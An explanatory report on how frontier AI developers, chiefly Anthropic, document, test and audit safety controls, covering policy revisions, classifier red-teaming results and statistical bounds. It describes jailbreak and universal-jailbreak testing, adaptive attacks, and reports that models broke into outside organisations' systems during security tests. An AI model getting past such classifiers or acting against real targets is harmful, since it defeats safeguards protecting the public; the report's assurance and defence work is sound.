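# How AI Companies Document Their Safety Controls and Prove Them to Staff and Auditors

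## What a safety control is and what it takes to show that it works

A safety control is a technical measure, procedure or decision rule meant to reduce a stated risk from an AI system. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, use many such controls, including filters that stop a model from answering certain requests, limits on access to the files that hold the model, and rules about who may approve a release. Writers on AI governance borrowed the term "control" from accounting. A bank that requires two signatures on every large payment has a control against fraud, and an auditor can ask to see the signatures. The writers adopted this vocabulary because most people who depend on an AI company's controls never see them at work and have to judge them from documents.

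Safety controls include safeguards, security measures and organisational rules. Safeguards act on a model or its use. Examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and running a classifier, a program that reads a conversation and stops it when the content looks harmful. Security measures protect the model against theft and tampering. They matter mostly because a thief who copied the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, could run it without any of the company's filters. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treated safeguards and security separately when it reported on its "AI Safety Level 3" protections in May 2025, using one standard for deployment and another for security. Organisational rules set out who decides what, and on what evidence. For example, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provided for a Responsible Scaling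 Officer and let staff report breaches to that officer anonymously.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) sort controls in nearly the same way, into model, system and governance levels, and point out what each level leaves uncovered. Training a model to reliably refuse harmful requests does not protect its weights from theft. Reviewing the monitoring can show whether staff would catch a successful attack, but not how often attacks succeed. A board can follow its oversight procedures correctly while the technical controls fail.

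### From a risk to a conclusion

A control can be shown to work only against something specific, so accountants start from a control objective. The AICPA (2019), the professional body of American accountants, defines this as the aim or purpose of specified controls and ties it to the risks those controls should mitigate. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a listed company's controls over its financial reporting, the objective is the specific target against which auditors judge whether a control is effective.

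One risk, for example, is that an employee copies a model's weights and takes them out of the company. The control objective might be that no copy leaves the company's servers without the consent of two authorised people. The control is software that blocks a transfer until a second person approves it, and the record is the log of transfers and approvals. To test the control, an auditor samples transfers from the servers' own network data and checks the log for matching approvals. The auditor might then conclude that every sampled transfer between January and June had a second approval. This conclusion covers only that objective and that period.

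Real risks have more steps, and a company usually sets several controls along the way. Gomez and colleagues consider the case in which outsiders use a model for a catastrophic cyberattack. They trace the path from the model's capability to the harm and mark the points where a control could interrupt it: the capability test before release, the classifier, the monitoring of use, the response to incidents, and the release decision. Poor records can undermine any of these controls. In a hypothetical audit finding they provide, a company deletes conversation data on its normal schedule before investigators can reach it, and so cannot establish the cause of an incident.

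### Design effectiveness and operating effectiveness

A control can fail because it was badly designed or because nobody carried it out, and auditors test for the two failures separately. Design effectiveness means that the control would reduce the risk if it ran as described. AS 2201 adds that the people running it must have the necessary authority and competence. Operating effectiveness means that the control did run as described over a stated period.

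A control can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the two-person rule for weights applies to the main servers but not to the backups. The log could show perfect compliance for a year while anyone with access to the backups copies the weights. The opposite failure is at least as common in ordinary business. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented risk registers and incident policies but had not patched known vulnerabilities, which the attackers used.

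The PCAOB standard also ranks ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and independently carrying out the control again. Asking staff is never enough by itself. Tests over a longer period provide more evidence than tests over a shorter one. Under the standard, an auditor must test a control directly and may not conclude that it is effective just because no errors have turned up. By the same reasoning, the lack of any known biological attack planned with a chatbot is weak evidence that chatbot filters work, since there may have been few attempts or nobody may have noticed them.

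The comparison with accounting has limits. Under AS 2201, an auditor can carry forward last year's conclusion about a fully automated control if the program has not changed and the company's controls over program changes are sound. That is reasonable for software that adds up invoices, but a classifier can become less effective even when its code stays the same, because adversaries find new ways around it. Gomez and colleagues therefore rate assurance about models as the kind that goes out of date fastest. The accounting standard also allows some deviations, because it requires reasonable rather than absolute assurance. It is harder to decide how many deviations to allow in a control against mass-casualty weapons, because a single failure might enable an attack.

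### Evaluation, verification, audit and assurance

People in the field often use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, such as testing how often a classifier misses dangerous requests. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, for example by checking the company's published miss rate against the underlying data. In an audit, which can include both, a qualified party systematically examines a company's activities, records, technology and claims to establish whether the company's statements are accurate or whether it meets stated standards.

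Assurance is the justified confidence a reader can take from such work. Its level depends on how much the auditors examined, what access they had and which methods they used. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four levels. Auditors can work for the company they audit. Many large companies have an internal audit unit, which *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) describes as independent of senior management and answerable to the board.

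### A classifier against biological weapons

In this example, the risk is that someone uses a model to help build a biological weapon. The objective is that the model gives such a person no meaningful help through any channel the company offers. The control is a classifier that screens exchanges as they happen and blocks the dangerous ones. A company might present five pieces of evidence that the classifier works.

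The specification shows what the company intended. In a published safeguards plan, Anthropic describes classifiers that block uses of concern in real time, backed by more powerful ones that search afterwards for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). A reader can judge from such a plan whether the design fits the risk, but not whether the running system matches the plan. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that outside testers got refusals when they queried one of Anthropic's models on medical-school anatomy and physiology, and on routine descriptions of inherited metabolic disease. Anthropic's documentation describes a classifier aimed at content that could help malicious actors. Either that classifier blocked far more than its specification describes or an undocumented mechanism caused the refusals, and the testers could not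 tell which.

A test result shows how a particular version of a control held up against particular attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four classifier systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that red-teamers, people hired or invited to attack a system, find per thousand queries. The rate is 1,000 × V/Q for V vulnerabilities in Q queries, so it depends on which queries are counted. The paper counts only those from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, presumably to leave out people who were not really attacking. It also gives refusal rates on ordinary traffic in the first week after deployment, as a measure of the burden on legitimate users. If Q independent queries turn up no vulnerability, the true rate per query could still be as high as about 3/Q at 95% confidence, and even that bound may not hold for attackers who learn from each attempt,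 because their queries are not independent. A test also cannot show that the classifier is switched on for customers.

The deployment log covers that last point by recording the exchanges the classifier read and what it did with them. If the classifier reads a share *c* of all dangerous requests and catches a share *d* of those it reads, it stops *c* × *d* of the total. With *c* at 0.90 and *d* at 0.99, about 11 dangerous requests in 100 get through, and the classifier never read 10 of those 11. Red-teaming estimates *d*. The log helps estimate *c* only if someone compares it with an independent count of traffic, because it omits requests that the classifier never read.

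Anthropic had this failure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an account of the company's August 2026 risk report, the blocking classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on any traffic through Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk with models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so anyone who reviewed the log in those eleven months would have found no trace of the problem.

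An exception list shows who the company knowingly exempted from a control. Some exemptions are legitimate, such as those for vaccine research, and Anthropic's safeguards plan states that some users get models without classifier restrictions. A good list gives a reason, an approver and an end date for each entry, but it includes only exceptions that somebody knew about. For example, outside vendors had vetted the contractors on Anthropic's platforms, and Anthropic says many of those vendors lacked screening that could keep out people seeking chemical or biological weapons.

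The sign-off shows that a person with authority accepted the evidence on a given date, and its value depends on what that person knew. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic published a risk report that rated the risk as very low. The company has since acknowledged that the report did not consider the human-feedback platforms, and it has raised the February rating to low.

The gap appears to have done little or no harm. Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 screen every message that people sent on the platforms in the affected period, and the screen flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, though Anthropic did the review itself and relied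 on its own model for the first pass. The review doesn't show that the control worked, because the control was off. Anthropic wrote that finding the gap made it more likely that other, similar problems existed.

### Who reads the evidence

The staff who build and run a control see the raw material, but usually only the part their job requires. Logs contain customers' conversations and test reports contain attacks that succeeded, so circulating them widely is a risk. Gomez and colleagues would limit auditors' access in the same way. Generalists would read policies and governance documents, while technical evaluators would examine model weights and red-teaming logs in a sealed environment that lets no data out.

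A board needs enough information to decide whether to release a model or spend more on protecting it, but it gets summaries, generally prepared by the managers it oversees. At Anthropic, some of this oversight falls to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to hold the company to its public mission. Since April 2026, the policy has entitled the Trust to regular briefings, according to Anthropic's list of changes, and has let it request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. The Trust had not requested a review of the August report, as the blogger thezvi (2026) noted with some disapproval in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

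External auditors and reviewers may see more than the public does, on terms they agree with the company. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report and other materials from the company for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), so it could comment on the redactions as well as the argument. Someone who has only the published text cannot tell whether a missing passage would change the conclusion.

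The last audiences are regulators and the public. Brundage and colleagues propose sending full audit reports to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and publishing a summary or redacted version for everyone else. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provides for publishing risk reports online, with redactions to protect information such as training methods and the names of partner organisations. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of what a classifier blocks would help people get past it. But a company could give the same reason for redacting passages that are merely embarrassing.

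### The company as its own witness

In nearly all of this, the company designs the control, tests it, keeps the records and decides who may see them. Brundage and colleagues compare this to students checking their own homework. They note that the company has access but lacks credibility, and that independent outsiders often lack access. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information. Financial auditors follow stricter rules. AS 2201 forbids them to rely on the work of people with little objectivity, however competent those people are, and an auditor whose client restricts the scope of the work must withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

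Sometimes an outsider has the evidence before the company does. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute ran one test challenge 122 times on several models with safeguards removed, and in ten runs the models acted against real targets on the internet. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its August report, according to rud.is (2026). More often, officials have to ask the company for evidence. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests, the office of US Representative Casar (2026) sent a follow-up letter listing questions the company had not fully answered. In one, the office asked which models and what period Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs had covered, and whether the company could now affirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones.

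## Published safety policies and whether companies keep them

Frontier developers set out their promises about the most severe risks in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks the company tracks, how it tests for them and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic released its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company credits it with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks too, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The research institute GovAI says in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that such frameworks also influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times and keeps old versions online with a changelog, so readers can follow a promise from one version to the next.

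### What a framework contains

A framework normally names the risks, sets a threshold for each, and describes the tests, the controls and who makes the decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Another threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. The last covers the automation of research, especially AI research.

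The research threshold is easier to apply than one that depends on judging what counts as "significantly help", because it includes numbers. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Anthropic also considers it met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the rate would contain two normal years of progress, which is a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the input need not produce twice the progress.

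The arithmetic is exact, but the baseline is hard to establish. Anthropic has to compare the current pace with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI, and with the pace it would expect now without that help. Nobody can observe that last pace, so Anthropic has to estimate it itself.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists the controls it plans to use and, in a separate column, what it thinks the whole industry should do. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

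### What the company must record and show

Version 3.4 is fairly precise about procedure. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, describing its models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. It must disclose each redaction and give the full text to at least 200 employees. If it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It must document every staff report of a possible breach and its findings, and update the board each quarter. An outside party checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. An auditor could test compliance with most of these duties by comparing dates and asking for documents.

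The policy is much vaguer about evidence that a control works. Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" but doesn't name a test or miss rate for judging this. It says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, so it asks developers for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. It also concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development when models reach the research threshold, but the policy gives no retention period.

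When Anthropic describes a control in a risk report, it must either follow that description or track and report noteworthy departures from it. This partly makes up for the details its policy leaves out, because readers can hold the company to what it wrote in the report, provided the company notices its own departures.

### Fixed requirements, 2023 to 2025

The early versions of Anthropic's policy had stricter wording. The 2023 policy defined levels of capability and matched each to a set of required protections, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The pledge remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable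 of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

The requirements around the pledge changed sooner. In version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement for a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It doubled the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to prioritise frequent testing over better methods. It also turned one threshold, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing but not automatically require stronger safeguards.

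On the same day, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy, which found four lapses. The company had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, as one reading of the text required. Some evaluations had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk, and the list gives no reason to doubt this. But in three of the four cases, Anthropic responded partly by rewording the policy. It extended the interval between evaluations, clarified the requirement about placeholder tests and replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement. The changes may well have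 been sensible, but because of them a clean record under the new rules would not show that compliance had improved.

Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March it added a threshold for weapons programmes run by moderately resourced states, and it dropped its commitment to define the evaluations for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May it narrowed the security standard for AI Safety Level 3. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat it had in mind required many people to use an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to make this possible than a stolen copy.

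By early 2026, the thresholds had become hard to apply. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it determined that the model had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

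### Version 3.0 and the broken-promise charge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it dropped the general pledge to stop if adequate protections were missing.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The total risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also found lists of specific controls too rigid for models that did not exist yet. Anthropic said in a blog post, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic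 revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, that it had hoped policies like its own would become industry standards or inform laws, but that only some of this had happened.

Anthropic's policy still requires it to delay in two cases. If one of its models has crossed the research threshold and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can already make such an argument, it must delay until it matches their protections. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. The policy doesn't require a delay in the most likely case, a close race in which some competitors are careless.

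thezvi's objection is that people had relied on the old pledge. He credits Anthropic with announcing openly that it would not keep its earlier promises, but he holds that it broke them all the same and made later trust harder, both in Anthropic and between companies and governments. In a second post on the new policy, he calls version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since the company can change it at any time. He also passes on an argument from the policy researcher Peter Wildeford. If Anthropic does not meet the standards it recommends to everyone, at least while it is in the lead, its experiment in voluntary self-government has largely failed.

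thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts that the objection came up again in October, when the critic Nathan Calvin included the dropped pledge in a list of complaints about Anthropic. He added that the company had been the first to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Anthropic says it handles legal requirements in separate documents so that its main policy can focus on the most serious risks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin with a list of choices the company had made to its own disadvantage, including strict biological filtering, a delay to its Mythos model and support for California's law.

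Anthropic says it always meant the policy to be a living document, and the early revisions support this. But a reader could expect changes to test intervals and definitions without expecting the company to remove the central condition, especially when the company itself used the words "public commitment". The rules for changing the policy give such a reader little protection. The board approves revisions after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Anyone who relies on a clause in the policy to decide whether to work for the company, or how strictly to regulate it, is therefore relying on the judgement of its future leaders.

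### A roadmap that the company grades itself

Version 3.0 replaced fixed requirements with the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with dates. The goals cover security, safeguards, alignment (keeping models from causing harm of their own accord) and policy. Anthropic says they are "not hard commitments", but it promises to grade its progress publicly and to try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot reach it. It hopes that publishing the dates will help it finish work that involves several departments and competes with commercial priorities.

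Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the old wording of each goal alongside the company's verdict on it. By 19 October, six goals were no longer on the list.

| Goal | Target date | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed by 2 April, with two projects |
| Write an internal report on keeping customer data for safety purposes | 1 April 2026 | Completed 29 March; no follow-up goal |
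| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Completed by 8 July |
| Carry out the first stage of the two security projects | 15 May (one project, later moved) and 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October 2026 |

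The jailbreak goal has the best evidence behind it. Anthropic built an automated attacker and compared it with people who had earned or sought rewards for breaking its biological-weapons classifiers. Across 24 pairings of eight questions with three generations of classifier, the attacker beat the best human submission 23 times and matched it once. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Beating the best submission is a demanding test, but it doesn't measure variety, and hundreds of people may find kinds of jailbreak that a count of wins misses. The published comparison also leaves out chemical weapons, which the goal had covered.

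The constitution goal shows how much the choice of verdict matters. Anthropic had promised to check its training data systematically against the constitution, its public account of how Claude should behave. It ran the check, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. Finding nothing new is a reasonable ground for dropping a control. But Anthropic also wrote that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended, and it gave no reason. An outside grader might have marked that part as missed. Anthropic instead retired the whole goal 18 days after the target date, saying it wanted to reconsider which goals help most.

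In May the company publicly moved one deadline, giving itself four and a half more months to study what its work would look like under extreme security, because it wanted the staff to work on more general security improvements. In October it called the work broadly achieved but noted that it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original description. None of the six verdicts is "failed". Readers can find these changes because the archive keeps the earlier text.

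### A threshold met under revised rules

Anthropic has revised version 3.0 four times. The research threshold changed twice, which affects what counts as crossing it. The February text referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either faster gains in AI capabilities or more productive researchers. In version 3.1, released in April, Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities. Its policy page called this a clarification that did not significantly change the substance, but the changelog inside the policy lists "some substantive changes" to the definition. Anthropic writes the changelog itself, so readers still have to compare the versions.

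Under Version 3.4, AI tools do not meet the threshold if they only offset a slowdown in AI progress. For example, if progress would otherwise have slowed to half its former pace and AI tools restored it, the tools would have doubled the rate compared with a world without them, but the trend would be flat. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a flat trend gives little reason to expect that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes this change in a section on policy changes since the previous report, so readers can at least tell which definition applied.

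Four months after that revision, Anthropic declared in a document for investors that the threshold had been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article credited to Zinner and a bot, compares three versions of the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On 2 November Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met it, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. In its report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that this model had not met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows a determination based on expected progress across models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's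 newsroom or on its policy page. Shares were due to start trading on 19 November, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays a report by Gizmodo. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which gives a company a reason to be careful that a voluntary policy does not.

The determination triggers a list of planned measures. One is to log critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training data inconsistent with the constitution. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported that it no longer routinely ran its check of training data against the constitution. It wrote in the filing that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

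Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that at the end of November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that it also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Both draw on an essay by Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Mathur, Amodei attributed the delay to higher safety standards and said that no incident had prompted it. He also said that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. That makes it hard to see how Anthropic could have had the clear evidence of a lead that would have obliged it to wait. In February Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to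 pause, so its decision to pause in November is some evidence against the prediction that the new policy would never get in the way of business, though a six-week delay is a modest test.

### What outsiders can grade

A published policy proves that a company adopted a rule on a certain date. Outside scorers also try to judge whether the company followed the rule, but they have to rely on what it discloses. Under version 3.4, they can check whether a risk report came out within six months, whether it marks its redactions and whether the changelog is up to date, but they can only learn whether 200 employees received the full text, or whether someone investigated a complaint properly, if the company or an employee tells them.

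A score based on public documents therefore tends to reward companies that write a lot. In late February 2026, a careful reader of Anthropic's long new policy and its risk report could not have learned that the classifiers were off for its contractors. Such a score can also penalize a company that has good controls but publishes little about them, because a scorer cannot tell a missing control from an undisclosed one.

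Access to the private text can change the assessment even when the public text is accurate. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR, which had read the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. METR thought that the public version understated the acceleration. It also considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The November determination is even harder for outsiders to check, because it depends on forecasts for future models, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing forecasts of this kind.

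## Tests of safeguards before and after release

Holding Anthropic to its promise about the robustness of its classifiers requires knowing how the initial classifiers performed in testing. In a safeguard test, people or programs try to get forbidden help from a model, and the result means little without a record of the test conditions. According to the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a developer should first state what its safeguards must prevent, which attackers it is considering and what it assumes about them. It should then list the safeguards, collect evidence that they are sufficient, plan regular retests and explain why all this justifies its conclusion. The institute wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or at least assess it.

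### Anthropic's first classifier test

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop attackers without scientific training who want help with the many steps of making a weapon. Such attackers cannot tell wrong answers from right ones, so they need reliable, detailed answers to nearly every question. The researchers therefore looked for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get past the safeguards on the great majority of questions in a field.

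The researchers' test set was ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack the system through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding security flaws. They described the system's architecture to these red-teamers and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. About 183 took part actively. The researchers estimated from usage logs that the total effort was 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They warn that this estimate may be too high because they calibrated it against the participants' own reports.

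To set a pass mark, the researchers put the questions to a model without safeguards and had a language model turn the answers into marking schemes. A question counted as answered if the attacker's text scored at least half the average for the unguarded answers. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but none answered more than five when the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave.

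These numbers depend on the questions and the grading. Attackers succeeded on one question in only four reports and on another in more than 30, so a different ten questions might have given a different picture. The most successful attackers mostly exploited the grading scheme, with text that scored well but was probably much less useful than an answer from a model without safeguards. The researchers acknowledge that their grader had trouble telling general knowledge from practical help, which could make a safeguard look either weaker or stronger than it is.

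One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The cause was an installation mistake that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers did not count this against the classifier, which is fair if the question is how well it recognises dangerous text. But the control objective is to deny the attacker meaningful help, and by that measure the control failed.

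The version that withstood thousands of hours of human attack also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it useless as a product. A later version, built to stop chemical-weapons questions, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, against 14% for the same model without classifiers. Anthropic's promise about its "initial" classifiers does not specify which version sets the baseline.

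### What a clean result allows

Suppose that a safeguard fails with the same probability *p* in every trial and that the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials all come out clean is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a long clean run is unlikely, so a clean run is evidence that *p* is small. To find how small, one looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

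(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives the bound of about 3/*n* mentioned earlier. With 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1%. If the true failure rate were higher, more than 95% of 300-trial tests would include at least one failure. A developer would need about 30,000 clean trials to lower the bound to 0.01%.

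By the same formula, if a safeguard fails on 1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of getting past it at least once.

The bound also depends on what counts as a trial. In Anthropic's first test, the natural unit is the person. If none of 183 active red-teamers found a universal jailbreak, up to 1.6% of similar people, given similar time and pay, might still find one. Counting each query as a trial would give a far smaller bound, but one person's queries are not independent. Even the 1.6% figure assumes that real attackers resemble the volunteers. The researchers point out that they paid out once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so people had little reason to look for anything stronger.

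### Comparing four classifiers

Anthropic kept looking for weaknesses in its early design, which had one classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's answers. It found two classes of attack that worked because neither classifier examined the whole exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the replacement, an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the answer in the context of the question. It also describes two systems that use less compute, in which a quick first check selects the conversations to examine more closely.

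This time the red-teamers had eight questions. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of them with half the detail it would give without safeguards. The last column of the table extends the bound above to tests with some failures. It gives the highest true failure rate compatible with the number of failures at 95% confidence, assuming the attempts were independent.

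| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Upper bound per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.024 |

The paper ranks the production system first for robustness, and its observed vulnerability rate is the lowest, but it also had the fewest attempts. If it had been exactly as weak as the last generation, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The improvement is therefore likely but not certain. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the bounty and the questions over time.

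In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the production system, attackers found one vulnerability. It took 30 hours to find and did not produce answers to all eight questions. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the system refused 0.05% of queries. Dangerous requests are presumably much rarer than that, so nearly all of these refusals would have affected legitimate users. An average over all traffic also doesn't show whether some users are refused more often than others. Sharma and colleagues had found that the extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions.

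### Why adaptive attackers break the formula

The formula treats attempts as independent, each with the same chance of success. A real attacker sees a refusal, works out what may have caused it and tries something else, so the chance of success may be much higher on the five-hundredth attempt than on the first. Failures also cluster, because an attacker who finds a working method can reuse it and share it, and the safeguard may then fail close to 100% of the time against anyone who has it.

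Suppose 300 clean trials consist of ten attack ideas, each tried in 30 slightly different wordings. If wording makes little difference, the test contains ten independent trials rather than 300, and the bound rises from 1% to 26%.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers four families of automated attack on two of Anthropic's models. The models stopped almost all the attacks that only disguised a request in a fixed way. Most of the successful attacks adjusted themselves after each reply, so a fixed list of prompts would have missed them.

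Anthropic's two-stage system, another example, has the lowest upper bound in the table. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. That result did not carry over to better-equipped testers: according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

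### Time and cost as measures

Skilled attackers have so far always succeeded eventually, so some testers report how long it took. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records vulnerabilities in every system the institute has tested, but also a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives times consistent with this figure, from ten minutes to seven hours. It also reports that getting help with biological misuse took five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes. The institute attributes such differences mainly to how much effort and money a company has put into its defences, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

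The research organisation FAR.AI instead estimates what a reliable jailbreak would cost. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reports testing four models under identical conditions and finding no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a sensible way to report that no jailbreak was found, because it includes the limit of the search.

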